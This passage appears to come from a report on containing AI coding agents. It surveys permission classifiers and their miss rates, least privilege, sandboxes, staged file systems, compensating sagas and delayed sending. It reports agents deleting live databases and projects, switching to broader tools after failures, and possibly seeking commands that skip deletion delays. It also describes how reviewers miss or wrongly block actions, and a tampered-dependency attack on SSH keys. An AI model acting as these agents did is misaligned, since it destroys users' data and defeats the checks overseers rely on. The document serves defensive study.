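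Researchers outside the companies have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which objects it covers or how much risk is acceptable. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

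Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviewed. Of the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks, and see no contradiction.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers blocked permitted actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so there was no statistical evidence that they distinguished between the two.

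When Yang and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A careful person with the same information would also have had to guess, or else ask.

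To test this explanation, they added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and submitted the recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

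Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened if the reviewer had only become stricter or more lenient. The Claude Code baseline differs from the 54% in the original runs because Claude Code's reviewer is inconsistent. It approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions over three rounds.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of another set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

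Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that no model, however capable, can supply information that only the user has, and that people must therefore stay involved. Yang and colleagues' results support the first claim and suggest that people contribute more by stating limits at the start than by approving commands later. However, the benchmark's scope sentences came from its answer key and were always complete, while an employee who has forgotten about yearly subscriptions will also leave them out of the scope.

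Even when the scope is clear, a reviewer that can't see earlier tool outputs may not know whose job a command would cancel, because the command may contain only the job's number. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. Hiding tool outputs from the classifier to protect it from planted instructions therefore makes it more likely to miss these cancellations.

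The other error occurred in Codex, whose reviewer rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it described the action as reversible, limited or small. Letting an agent make a reversible mistake can be reasonable, but the disputed ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's registry suggest that it is easy to misjudge whether an action can be undone, so a reviewer's belief that it can needs checking.

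### Showing the reviewer the effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues address the problem of `make clean` with a system called Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves the state of a closed container, runs the command there without network access, and holds back the output. It records changed files, reads of passwords and attempted connections. An AI reviewer then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the old state and tells the agent why.

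The evaluation of Caper used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and replacing it with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. Both used GPT-5.6-luna as the reviewer, so the test compares the two designs and doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier model.

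Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report of observed effects and 1.0% with it. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm was as low as with the real report, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it.

The gain was smaller on SABER, a more varied benchmark of 682 tasks, where Caper reduced harmful outcomes in Claude Code from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper also can't rehearse an action whose effects lie outside the container. It could report that the shop's agent had tried to contact the mail server, but it couldn't send the email and then take it back. The tool call already shows the email's recipients and text, but the reviewer still needs to see the subscription table.

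## Permissions and sandboxes

Unlike an approval gate, a permission doesn't depend on anyone's judgement when the agent acts. If the shop's agent has no credential that can delete customers, it can't delete the 38 subscribers, whatever it proposes and whoever approves it. The hard part is choosing permissions narrow enough to prevent harm but wide enough for the agent to do its work.

### Least privilege

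The usual rule in computer security is least privilege. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes a 1975 version, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" and have no access by default. Coding agents usually reverse that default and, once installed, can use the files, stored passwords and network connections of the person who runs them.

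Organisations seldom achieve least privilege even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Organisations have little reason to remove permissions that go unused.

Agents make unneeded permissions more dangerous, because an agent may try them when something else fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the task, but three had broader powers than it needed. Six models used a broader tool in more than 30% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after narrower tools had failed. It chose a broader tool at once in 5 tasks, after one narrower tool had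 failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The failures were temporary faults such as connection errors, and when GPT-5.2 switched, at least one narrower tool was still untried.

Permissions can be narrow in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels, which would apply to the shop as follows:

- Tools: the agent gets the database, payment and mail tools, but no shell.
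- Calls: it can use the payment tool only during the refund step.
- Arguments: it can refund only certain customers, up to a certain amount.
- Data: the query returns customer numbers and order dates, but no addresses.
- Delegation: if the agent hands the email to a second agent, that agent gets no database access.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to limit a tool's arguments as well as its name. For each of 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, they generated tool calls that the task didn't need and checked which ones different limits would allow. They weighted these calls by harm, from 1 for a reversible read or draft to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Limits that only specified the right tools by name allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, compared with 0.2% for limits that also fixed the arguments.

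In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment, and the agent also encounters a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to a stranger. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule about which tools the agent may use can't separate them. But the limits on arguments came from the benchmark's answer key, which has no equivalent in real work, and even those limits blocked about 9% of the calls that an average task needed.

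### Limits on the shop's agent

The table shows what some common limits would do if the shop's agent built its list of 412 customers without checking the subscriptions. The amounts are only examples.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The database credential can only read | The agent can't delete anyone | Mistaken refunds and emails; an employee may delete the same wrong customers by hand |
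| The credential can disable accounts but not delete them | No record is lost | 38 subscribers can't log in, and they still get the email |
| The database rejects the deletion of anyone with a running subscription | The 38 records survive | The 38 still get the email, unless it depends on a successful deletion |
| The agent works on a copy of the database, with a mail server that delivers nothing | The test harms nobody | The live run repeats any mistake that nobody noticed in the test |
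| Refunds can't exceed €50 each or €200 a day | Large mistaken payouts | Small mistaken refunds, the deletion and the email |
| The agent can delete 50 records and send 50 emails an hour | Most of the damage, if someone notices within the hour | The first 50 of each, and all 412 within nine hours if nobody notices |

Only the third limit targets the actual mistake, and whoever sets it up has to know about the subscriptions. The other limits are cruder, but they also work against mistakes nobody has foreseen.

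No limit in the table can block mistaken emails while allowing correct ones. The shop could withhold the mail tool, but then the agent couldn't finish the job. Permissions therefore protect better against actions the task doesn't need than against required actions with the wrong contents.

Designers also need to choose carefully which actions to limit. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, lets a user share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. This mode would prevent many losses, but not bad writes, which outnumbered deletions in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

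An agent's credential can be limited to one kind of action even if the service it uses offers only broad credentials. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with an intermediary program outside the sandbox. That program checks, for example, that the agent is sending its code to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real access token. The shop could similarly keep the database password in a small service that accepts only requests to disable a customer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a long-lived secret.

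Separate test and live systems need separate credentials too. Otherwise an agent doing development or test work can reach live data, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did.

Spending limits should be enforced by the payment service, where the agent can't exceed them by misreading an instruction. A per-charge limit of €50 would block a mistaken charge of €900 but not fifty mistaken charges of €9, so the shop would also want a daily limit.

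A rate limit mainly gives people time to intervene. If the 38 subscribers are spread evenly through the list, the first 50 deletions would include about five of them (50 × 38/412 ≈ 4.6). Someone still has to notice within the hour, so the limit needs an alarm. It must also count records rather than tool calls, because a single call can delete all 412 customers.

### Three guardrails in coding harnesses

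Coding agents are harder to limit, since their work can involve almost any program on a computer. Zhong and colleagues compared how six coding harnesses control access to files and found three kinds of guardrail:

- A policy on built-in tools. The harness itself carries out tools such as "read file" and "edit file", so it can check the location of each file and allow the access, refuse it or ask the user.
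- A filter on shell commands. The harness compares the text of a command with a list of patterns before running it.
- A sandbox. The operating system enforces its limits, which also apply to any program that a command starts.

Their settings differed a good deal in the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined:

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Default command filter | Sandbox |
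|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 rules | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
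| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 rules | Optional |

Of the 218 reports in which the harness was at least partly to blame, 147 involved at least one failed guardrail. In 77 of these, a policy covered the built-in tools but not the shell, so the agent could use a shell command to do what the policy forbade.

Filters are meant to close that gap, but they contributed to 52 reports. A filter checks the text of a command, but the harm depends on what the command does. Different commands can delete the same file, and one command, such as `make clean`, can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Adding more patterns to a filter helps only with commands that its author thought of.

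Sandboxes control effects directly, but they still contributed to 41 reports because their boundaries were in the wrong place. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests or building the program. Others didn't protect what was inside them, since an agent allowed to edit a project can also ruin it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that a sandbox also doesn't stop an agent with shell access from reading passwords stored in its environment's settings. It adds that some sandboxes turn off without warning when the computer lacks a feature they need, so users should check that theirs is running.

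Restricting an agent's network access has the same weakness. Anthropic concluded from its own products that allowing an agent to contact an internet address also allows it to use everything the address offers. The shop's agent needs the database, the payment system and the mail server, so its sandbox has to allow all three and can't prevent any of the harmful steps.

The other main fault, in 130 reports, was a fixed policy that didn't fit the work. The files an agent needs depend on the task, and often nobody knows them in advance. A policy loose enough for every task lets the agent overwrite a password file during some of them, and a strict policy blocks tasks the user wants done. The two groups add up to more than 218, so 59 reports must involve both a guardrail failure and a poorly fitting policy.

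These counts don't show which guardrail is best, because when a sandbox stops a bad deletion, there is no incident to report. The explanations don't depend on the counts, so they are still a reason to prefer controls that limit an action's effects.

Zhong and colleagues built one such control into YoloFS, an experimental file system. It asks the user whether to allow access to a particular file or folder, then applies the answer to every command. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 0.9 answers and 98% without it. A program answered the questions and always allowed access, so the test shows that users would face fewer questions but not that they would answer them better.

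### How users widen permissions

Users can undo most of these limits with a click. In manual mode, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code can approve an action once or create a standing rule that allows it from then on. It is hard to decide how broad such a rule should be. Zhong and colleagues describe a rule suggested in Codex that would either permit any edit of a certain type or cover only one long command that will never recur.

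Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any code in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half of that group has a very broad one, which is 24% of all active users.

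Outside evidence fits the lower figure better. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python code, 14.4% allowed any code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and 2.6% allowed any shell command. Some files may have had more than one of these rules, so at most 31.5% had any of them. The comparison is rough because one person can have many files, most developers don't publish theirs, and UpGuard's study came out in January. UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% had a rule forbidding anything.

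Some users go further and turn permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips the prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

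Wang, Li and Tian point out that such choices only widen access, because no product they studied has a systematic way to narrow it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes the same problem within a single run, where an agent gets access to a file for one part of a task and keeps it after that part is over. The paper proposes a system called PORTICO that withdraws the access when that part ends. In the shop, the agent would lose the payment tool once it had paid the nine refunds.

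### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

A sandbox can make users less tempted to switch protection off, because the agent can work inside it without asking for approval. The most prominent figure comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which reports an 84% fall in permission prompts in the company's internal usage but doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method of comparison. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026 without further detail, so it isn't a second measurement.

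Cursor reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. It doesn't describe its method either, and an agent may stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. It seems safe to conclude that sandboxes cut interruptions substantially, but the size of the reduction for a typical user is unknown.

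Neither figure measures harm. If a sandbox cuts a session's prompts from 100 to 16, the user will probably be less tired when a dangerous one appears. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts don't guarantee good answers, and most of the safety has to come from the sandbox's boundary.

### The cost of tight permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both how much protection limiting agents' permissions provides and how much work it blocks. The study used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9% of the total weight. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions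 it required raised this to 84.4%.

However, 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes these wrongly removed permissions, so it overstates the benefit. Before the tests, Noyan had required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and had set a minimum accuracy for the permissions granted. None of the settings met both requirements.

Whether 21% is tolerable depends on what happens when the agent lacks a permission it needs. If the task fails, employees will soon ask for the old permissions back. If the agent can request the missing permission, 100 tasks will produce about 21 requests, far fewer than if an employee had to approve every action. However, employees may grant all of these requests without thinking.

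Tighter limits don't always block more work. Sharma and colleagues tested Progent, which writes limits for each task and revises them as results come in, and AC4A, which writes them once at the start. They left similar shares of the weighted excess open, 10.3% and 11.1%. The agent completed 87.6% of the tasks with Progent, the same as without limits, but its completion rate with AC4A fell from 85.6% to 50.5%.

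Progent's limits are tight partly because it revises them during the task. When Sharma and colleagues froze the limits at the start of each task, the share left open rose to 16%, while the share of necessary calls allowed hardly changed. AC4A's losses must therefore come from something other than writing the limits in advance, perhaps from writing them badly.

How a harness explains a refusal can also affect what the agent does next. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agents kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked. The agents recovered much better after Cursor changed the error message to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access.

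When users can't grant an agent limited, temporary permission, they find their own ways around protections. One Cursor user in the 290 reports turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Permission to delete only the duplicates, expiring when the clean-up was done, would have let the agent do the job while the rest of the project stayed protected.

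## Staging, snapshots and other ways to undo

A temporary permission to delete duplicates doesn't help if the agent misjudges which files are duplicates. Someone can repair that mistake if the deleted files still exist somewhere, but this requires preparation before the agent acts. The harness can keep the agent's changes separate from the real data, save a copy of the old state, or delay the action's effects. If none of these is possible, a further action may still make up for most of the harm.

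### One command in YoloFS

YoloFS, the experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built, combines staging with snapshots. Staging means holding changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them, and a snapshot is a saved state to which the system can return. One of their examples is `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program written in the Rust language. Suppose the program relies on some outside code that an attacker has tampered with:

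1. The agent runs the command without anyone having to approve it.
2. The tampered code tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that works like a password for logging in to other computers. YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user which file it is trying to read. The user refuses. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the read anyway.
3. The tampered code also edits a settings file for the user's command line. YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the real file alone. Programs that the agent runs see the new version.
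4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which read the user refused.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the command, and tries again with different outside code.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them to the real files, discards them, or leaves them staged for later.

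The agent can move between snapshots, but only the user can commit changes or alter the access rules.

YoloFS copies an existing file only when a program opens it for writing. Deleting a file marks it as absent, and a snapshot is a marker in a log of changes. Going back to a snapshot adds an entry to the log and removes nothing, so the user can later inspect what the agent abandoned. In a test on the Linux source code, YoloFS ran as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

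Many programmers rely on Git to undo changes, but Git tracks only selected files in a project and often leaves out the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

### Tests with hidden side effects

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks the style of the code, also deletes or overwrites files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and Gemini CLI in nine. Codex asked to run the command outside its sandbox in all 11, but its request showed only the command, not the damage it would do.

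With YoloFS, Claude Code never damaged the real files. In eight of the 11 tasks, the agent saw from the list of changes that something was wrong and undid them. For example, it remarked that deleting two files was unusual for a style checker. In the other three, it took the damage for a normal part of the job and accepted it, but the changes stayed staged for the user to reject. One script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and two other commands had overwritten settings files.

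The shop's mistake resembles these three. If the shop staged its deletion, the summary would list 412 deleted records, as the agent expects. The list could reveal a change that doesn't belong in the task, but not that 38 of those deletions affect the wrong customers.

The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made damage easy to spot, although nobody told the agent to look for it. The tests also do not show how often an agent would undo good work by mistake. That seems to be rare in simple tasks, because Claude Code still completed nearly all of the 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS. It needed no permissions for work inside the project, compared with 0.8 per task without YoloFS.

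Staging can't undo a read. Once the agent has read a password, the harness has added it to the prompt and sent it to the model, and restoring a snapshot can't take it back, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads the SSH key. YoloFS also covers only files, so it would not have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's database. It might have asked the user before the agent read the token, if the file containing it was outside the project.

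### When an undo destroys later work

Discarding staged changes can't harm a colleague's work, because the real files never changed. Restoring a real file is riskier if someone else has edited it in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file:

| Later edit by a colleague | Put the whole old file back | Put it back only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions to remove only the agent's edit |
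|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each combination gave the same result on all four versions of the file. In a fourth scenario, the harness couldn't save the old file and withheld the agent's edit. The four scenarios produced 48 observations.

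They also tested six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, in 16 scenarios with two texts each. Two scenarios only read data. In five of the other 14, the undo worked. In three, a safeguard held back the undo to protect someone's later work. In the remaining six, the undo failed or lost something:

- Saving a new version in Git (a commit) while a merge of two lines of work was unfinished, then undoing it with a "soft reset", brought back the files and the history. But Git no longer had any record of the unfinished merge.
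- When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, a command to go back one commit removed the colleague's from the history and left the agent's in place.
- When the agent had selected only some of its changes for the next commit, undoing a reset selected the wrong version of the file.
- Deleting a new database table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind.
- Deleting a new table to which someone had since added a row also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would have reported success.
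- A rollback command did nothing, because the database had already made the agent's change final.

The outcomes were the same for both texts and when the whole experiment was repeated. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular weak points, so six out of 14 is not an estimate of how often undo fails in practice.

The method that worked for changed database rows was to save the old value and write it back only if the row still held the agent's value. The shop could similarly copy back only the 38 subscriber records from last night's backup. Loading the backup of the whole database would also recover the subscribers, but it would erase today's orders.

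### Compensation and the saga pattern

The shop's task also involves a payment system and a mail server, and no single snapshot covers all three. Database researchers proposed a way to handle work of this kind in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with long database jobs that keep other users waiting because they lock the data until they finish. Their solution was to split the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which finishes and releases its data. Each step gets a counter-step C that compensates for it. If the job stops after step j, the system runs the counter-steps in reverse order:

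T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

A counter-step changes the current state rather than restoring the old one. To cancel an airline seat, for example, it subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the earlier number would erase other people's later bookings. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* says more generally that compensation leads to a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed if the original step had never happened.

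In the shop, compensation works fairly well for the refunds. Suppose two of the nine customers who received refunds turn out to be subscribers, with €15 of store credit each. The counter-step gives them the credit back and lets them keep the money, so the mistake costs the shop €30. The harness needs a record of the amounts, and it has to restore the two customer records first so that there is an account to credit. Undoing the steps in reverse order ensures this, because the deletion came after the refunds. *Automated Compensation*, a University of Washington lecture slide, lists the two general requirements: the system must save whatever each counter-step needs and make sure the counter-step can still run.

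The email is harder to undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem. The shop can do that too, but subscribers will still remember the first email, and some may already have gone to a competitor. Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would also mean sending the correction before the harness had restored the accounts, so a subscriber who followed its link would find nothing there. Some actions, such as Garcia-Molina and Salem's example of firing a missile, may have no counter-step at all.

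A more basic problem is that someone has to discover the mistake first. A saga starts its counter-steps when a step fails or someone cancels the job, but all five of the shop's steps succeeded. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services that uses a numerical measure of severity to decide whether to keep or undo a repair. That may work when a bad repair makes the fault measurably worse, but a wrongly closed account may not show up in any such measure.

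### SagaLLM and repeated payments

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to language-model agents. In its main example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and then make five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. If the Cologne hotel, the fourth booking, is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order, and accepts any cancellation fees. It then replans the affected part of the trip.

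SagaLLM keeps the booking references and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context, because models can lose track of what has already happened. In a test about driving guests to a wedding, DeepSeek R1 responded to a 1:00 traffic alert by planning for a driver to set off for the airport at 1:00, although the driver had been there since 12:40. A model that makes this kind of mistake could also cancel the wrong booking.

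However, SagaLLM's tests were scheduling puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, run in March 2025 with models that are now old. Compensation meant cancelling part of a timetable, with no money or real bookings involved. Kang and colleagues later adapted SagaLLM's list of counter-steps for their own tests with simulated customer service. By their figures, their version raised the average task reward in seven of 18 combinations of model and task area, while POLAR raised it in eight. They do not present their version as a faithful copy of SagaLLM.

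Recovery can also do damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent that restarts from a saved state may repeat actions it has already taken. If the shop's harness crashes after the refunds and restarts from a snapshot taken before them, it will pay the nine customers twice, because the snapshot restores the agent's state but not the bank's. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

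The documentation for Restate, a program for running multi-step jobs, describes two remedies. The harness can attach a unique identifier to each request so that the payment service detects and ignores repeats. Some services also let a customer reserve first and confirm later. They usually cancel unconfirmed reservations automatically, which makes a reservation easier to undo than a completed booking.

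### Delayed sending

Few services let a sender take back a message, but a harness can hold the message before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's local changes in a shadow copy and puts its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the changes and messages together, then either commits the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

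Checking everything at the end can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single tool call. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key. Cordon records which results the agent derived from which sources, so it can trace the message back to the logs.

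Without protection, the agent carried out a forbidden action in all 45 of the risky workflows that Chen and colleagues tested. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14 of the 45 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon was designed to solve the kind of problem these workflows test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would stop other mistakes. Cordon also cut the average task time by about a quarter, not counting time spent waiting for approval, which may well be the biggest drawback of holding a message.

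*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. It holds back effects that can be delayed, lets reversible ones happen and compensates for them if the job fails, and blocks irreversible ones until the job is ready to commit. It prevents irreversible actions from happening too early only if someone has classified them correctly.

An outbox would give the shop time to catch the mistaken emails, but someone would still have to spot them. The employee asked the agent to notify inactive customers, so a check of permissions and data sources would probably find nothing wrong. Holding messages is also impractical when the next step depends on a reply. An agent that has to ask a supplier for a price can't leave the question in an outbox until the task is over.

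### Delayed deletion

Nobody outside the shop has a reason to complain about a held email, so an employee has to find the mistake. If the agent disables accounts some time before they are deleted, the affected customers can report the mistake themselves.

How well this works depends on how many people are affected and how often they log in. Suppose each subscriber logs in about once a month, at random times. If 38 accounts are wrongly disabled, the chance that at least one subscriber notices within 48 hours is 1 − e^(−38 × 2/30), or about 92%. If only one account is wrongly disabled, the chance is about 6% within 48 hours and 63% within 30 days. After one complaint, the shop will find the other 37 accounts only if it looks for the cause and doesn't just reopen the one account.

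This suggests a better order for the shop's task: disable the accounts, wait a few days, and only then send the emails and delete the records. A complaint during the wait could prevent both the emails and the deletions, though the subscribers would still lose access for a while.

A deletion delay has to cover every way of deleting the data. Railway's 48-hour delay didn't help PocketOS because it didn't yet apply to deletions made through the API. The agent must also not have permission to skip the delay. Otherwise, it may treat the delay as an obstacle to finishing the job and look for a command that deletes the data immediately.

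### Backups that the agent can't delete

A backup offers little protection if the agent's credential can delete it along with the original, as happened to the backups that Crane could see at PocketOS. Railway also had off-site copies, which the agent could not reach. An agent can likewise delete Git's history folder along with the working files. YoloFS prevents this by keeping its log and the old versions of files where the agent's commands cannot reach them.

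A drawback of separate authority is that the owner may have to wait for someone else to restore the data, as PocketOS did. The shop could avoid most of this wait by letting employees read the backup and copy individual records from it, while allowing only a separate account to change or delete it. The agent needs no access to the backup.

Someone also has to test the backup by restoring from it. The TV4 and Replit cases show that neither a backup's existence nor an agent's description of it is good evidence of what the owner can recover.

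### Does easy undo make people careless?

People may check less carefully for mistakes they know they can undo. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with agents. Zhong and colleagues' routine tasks involved no human reviewer, and their other 11 tasks tested whether the agent noticed the damage, not whether a user would have rejected it at the final review.

The indirect evidence suggests that reversibility affects how closely people check actions. Most practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were more reluctant to permit deletions than other actions, and Codex's reviewer was lenient towards some actions it considered reversible or limited. It is sensible to pay less attention to actions that really are reversible, but people may carry that habit over to actions they can't undo.

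Even a large drop in attention could be worth accepting. If people stop reviewing altogether once they have an undo system, they are still better off as long as the system repairs a larger share of the losses from an agent's mistakes than they would have caught. The system would need to repair more than 13.6% of the losses to beat the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and more than 59.6% to beat the rate Yan's participants achieved when they approved every action.

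But u is close to zero for the shop's email, so any drop in attention makes things worse. A final review that combines the email with hundreds of reversible file changes could cause such a drop. The employee would be more likely to notice the email if the harness showed a separate prompt for it, with a clear warning that nobody can recall it.

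## When agents stop or ask by themselves

The agent, as well as the harness, can prevent a mistaken deletion or email by stopping to ask before it acts. It has often just read the data that would reveal the problem, which a human reviewer may never see. But this safeguard relies on the same model that is about to make the mistake.

### Three judgements before the deletion

Before it deletes the 412 customer records, the shop's agent has to do three things:

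1. Notice that information is missing. The agent has assumed that anyone without a recent order is inactive. If it looked up the 412 customer numbers in the database's other tables, it would find the 38 yearly subscriptions.
2. See that the step can't be undone. The deletion command looks the same with or without a backup, so the agent has to find out whether a recent one exists and who can load it.
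3. Judge whether the user's words cover the step. "Clear out" could mean delete, disable or archive, and the employee never said "permanently".

The first matters most here, because a plain request to approve 412 deletions wouldn't remind the employee of the subscriptions. An agent that had looked up the numbers could ask, "38 of these customers pay yearly. Should I keep them?"

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly divide the reasons for stopping into three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, the tool call lacks a required input, and the agent should ask for that input by name. In a verification gap, the agent relies on something it hasn't confirmed, and it should run one limited check. In an authority gap, the user hasn't explicitly approved a high-impact step, and the agent should describe the step and ask.

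The shop's deletion has a verification gap, which is harder to detect than a specification gap because the agent must first realise that it has made an assumption. There is no specification gap, because the tool needs only customer numbers and the agent has 412 of them.

### Testing whether agents know when to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask. There are eight kinds of detail, which the table illustrates with the shop:

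| Reason to stop | What it could look like in the shop | Pairs handled correctly, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job | The agent has no mail tool | 67% |
| A tool fails | The payment system returns an error | 56% |
| A new risk emerges during the work | A file shows that a tax audit needs the records | 55% |
| A detail is missing | The employee doesn't say how long counts as inactive | 51% |
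| The request is ambiguous | "Clear out" could mean delete or disable | 39% |
| The stakes are high | Nobody has explicitly approved a permanent deletion | 36% |
| Instructions conflict | Delete the records, but keep the addresses in them | 33% |
| Evidence conflicts | One table suggests that a customer is inactive, another shows a subscription | 28% |

The shop's mistake is most like the last row, where the models did worst. It may be even harder to catch, because the shop's agent has not yet opened the second table.

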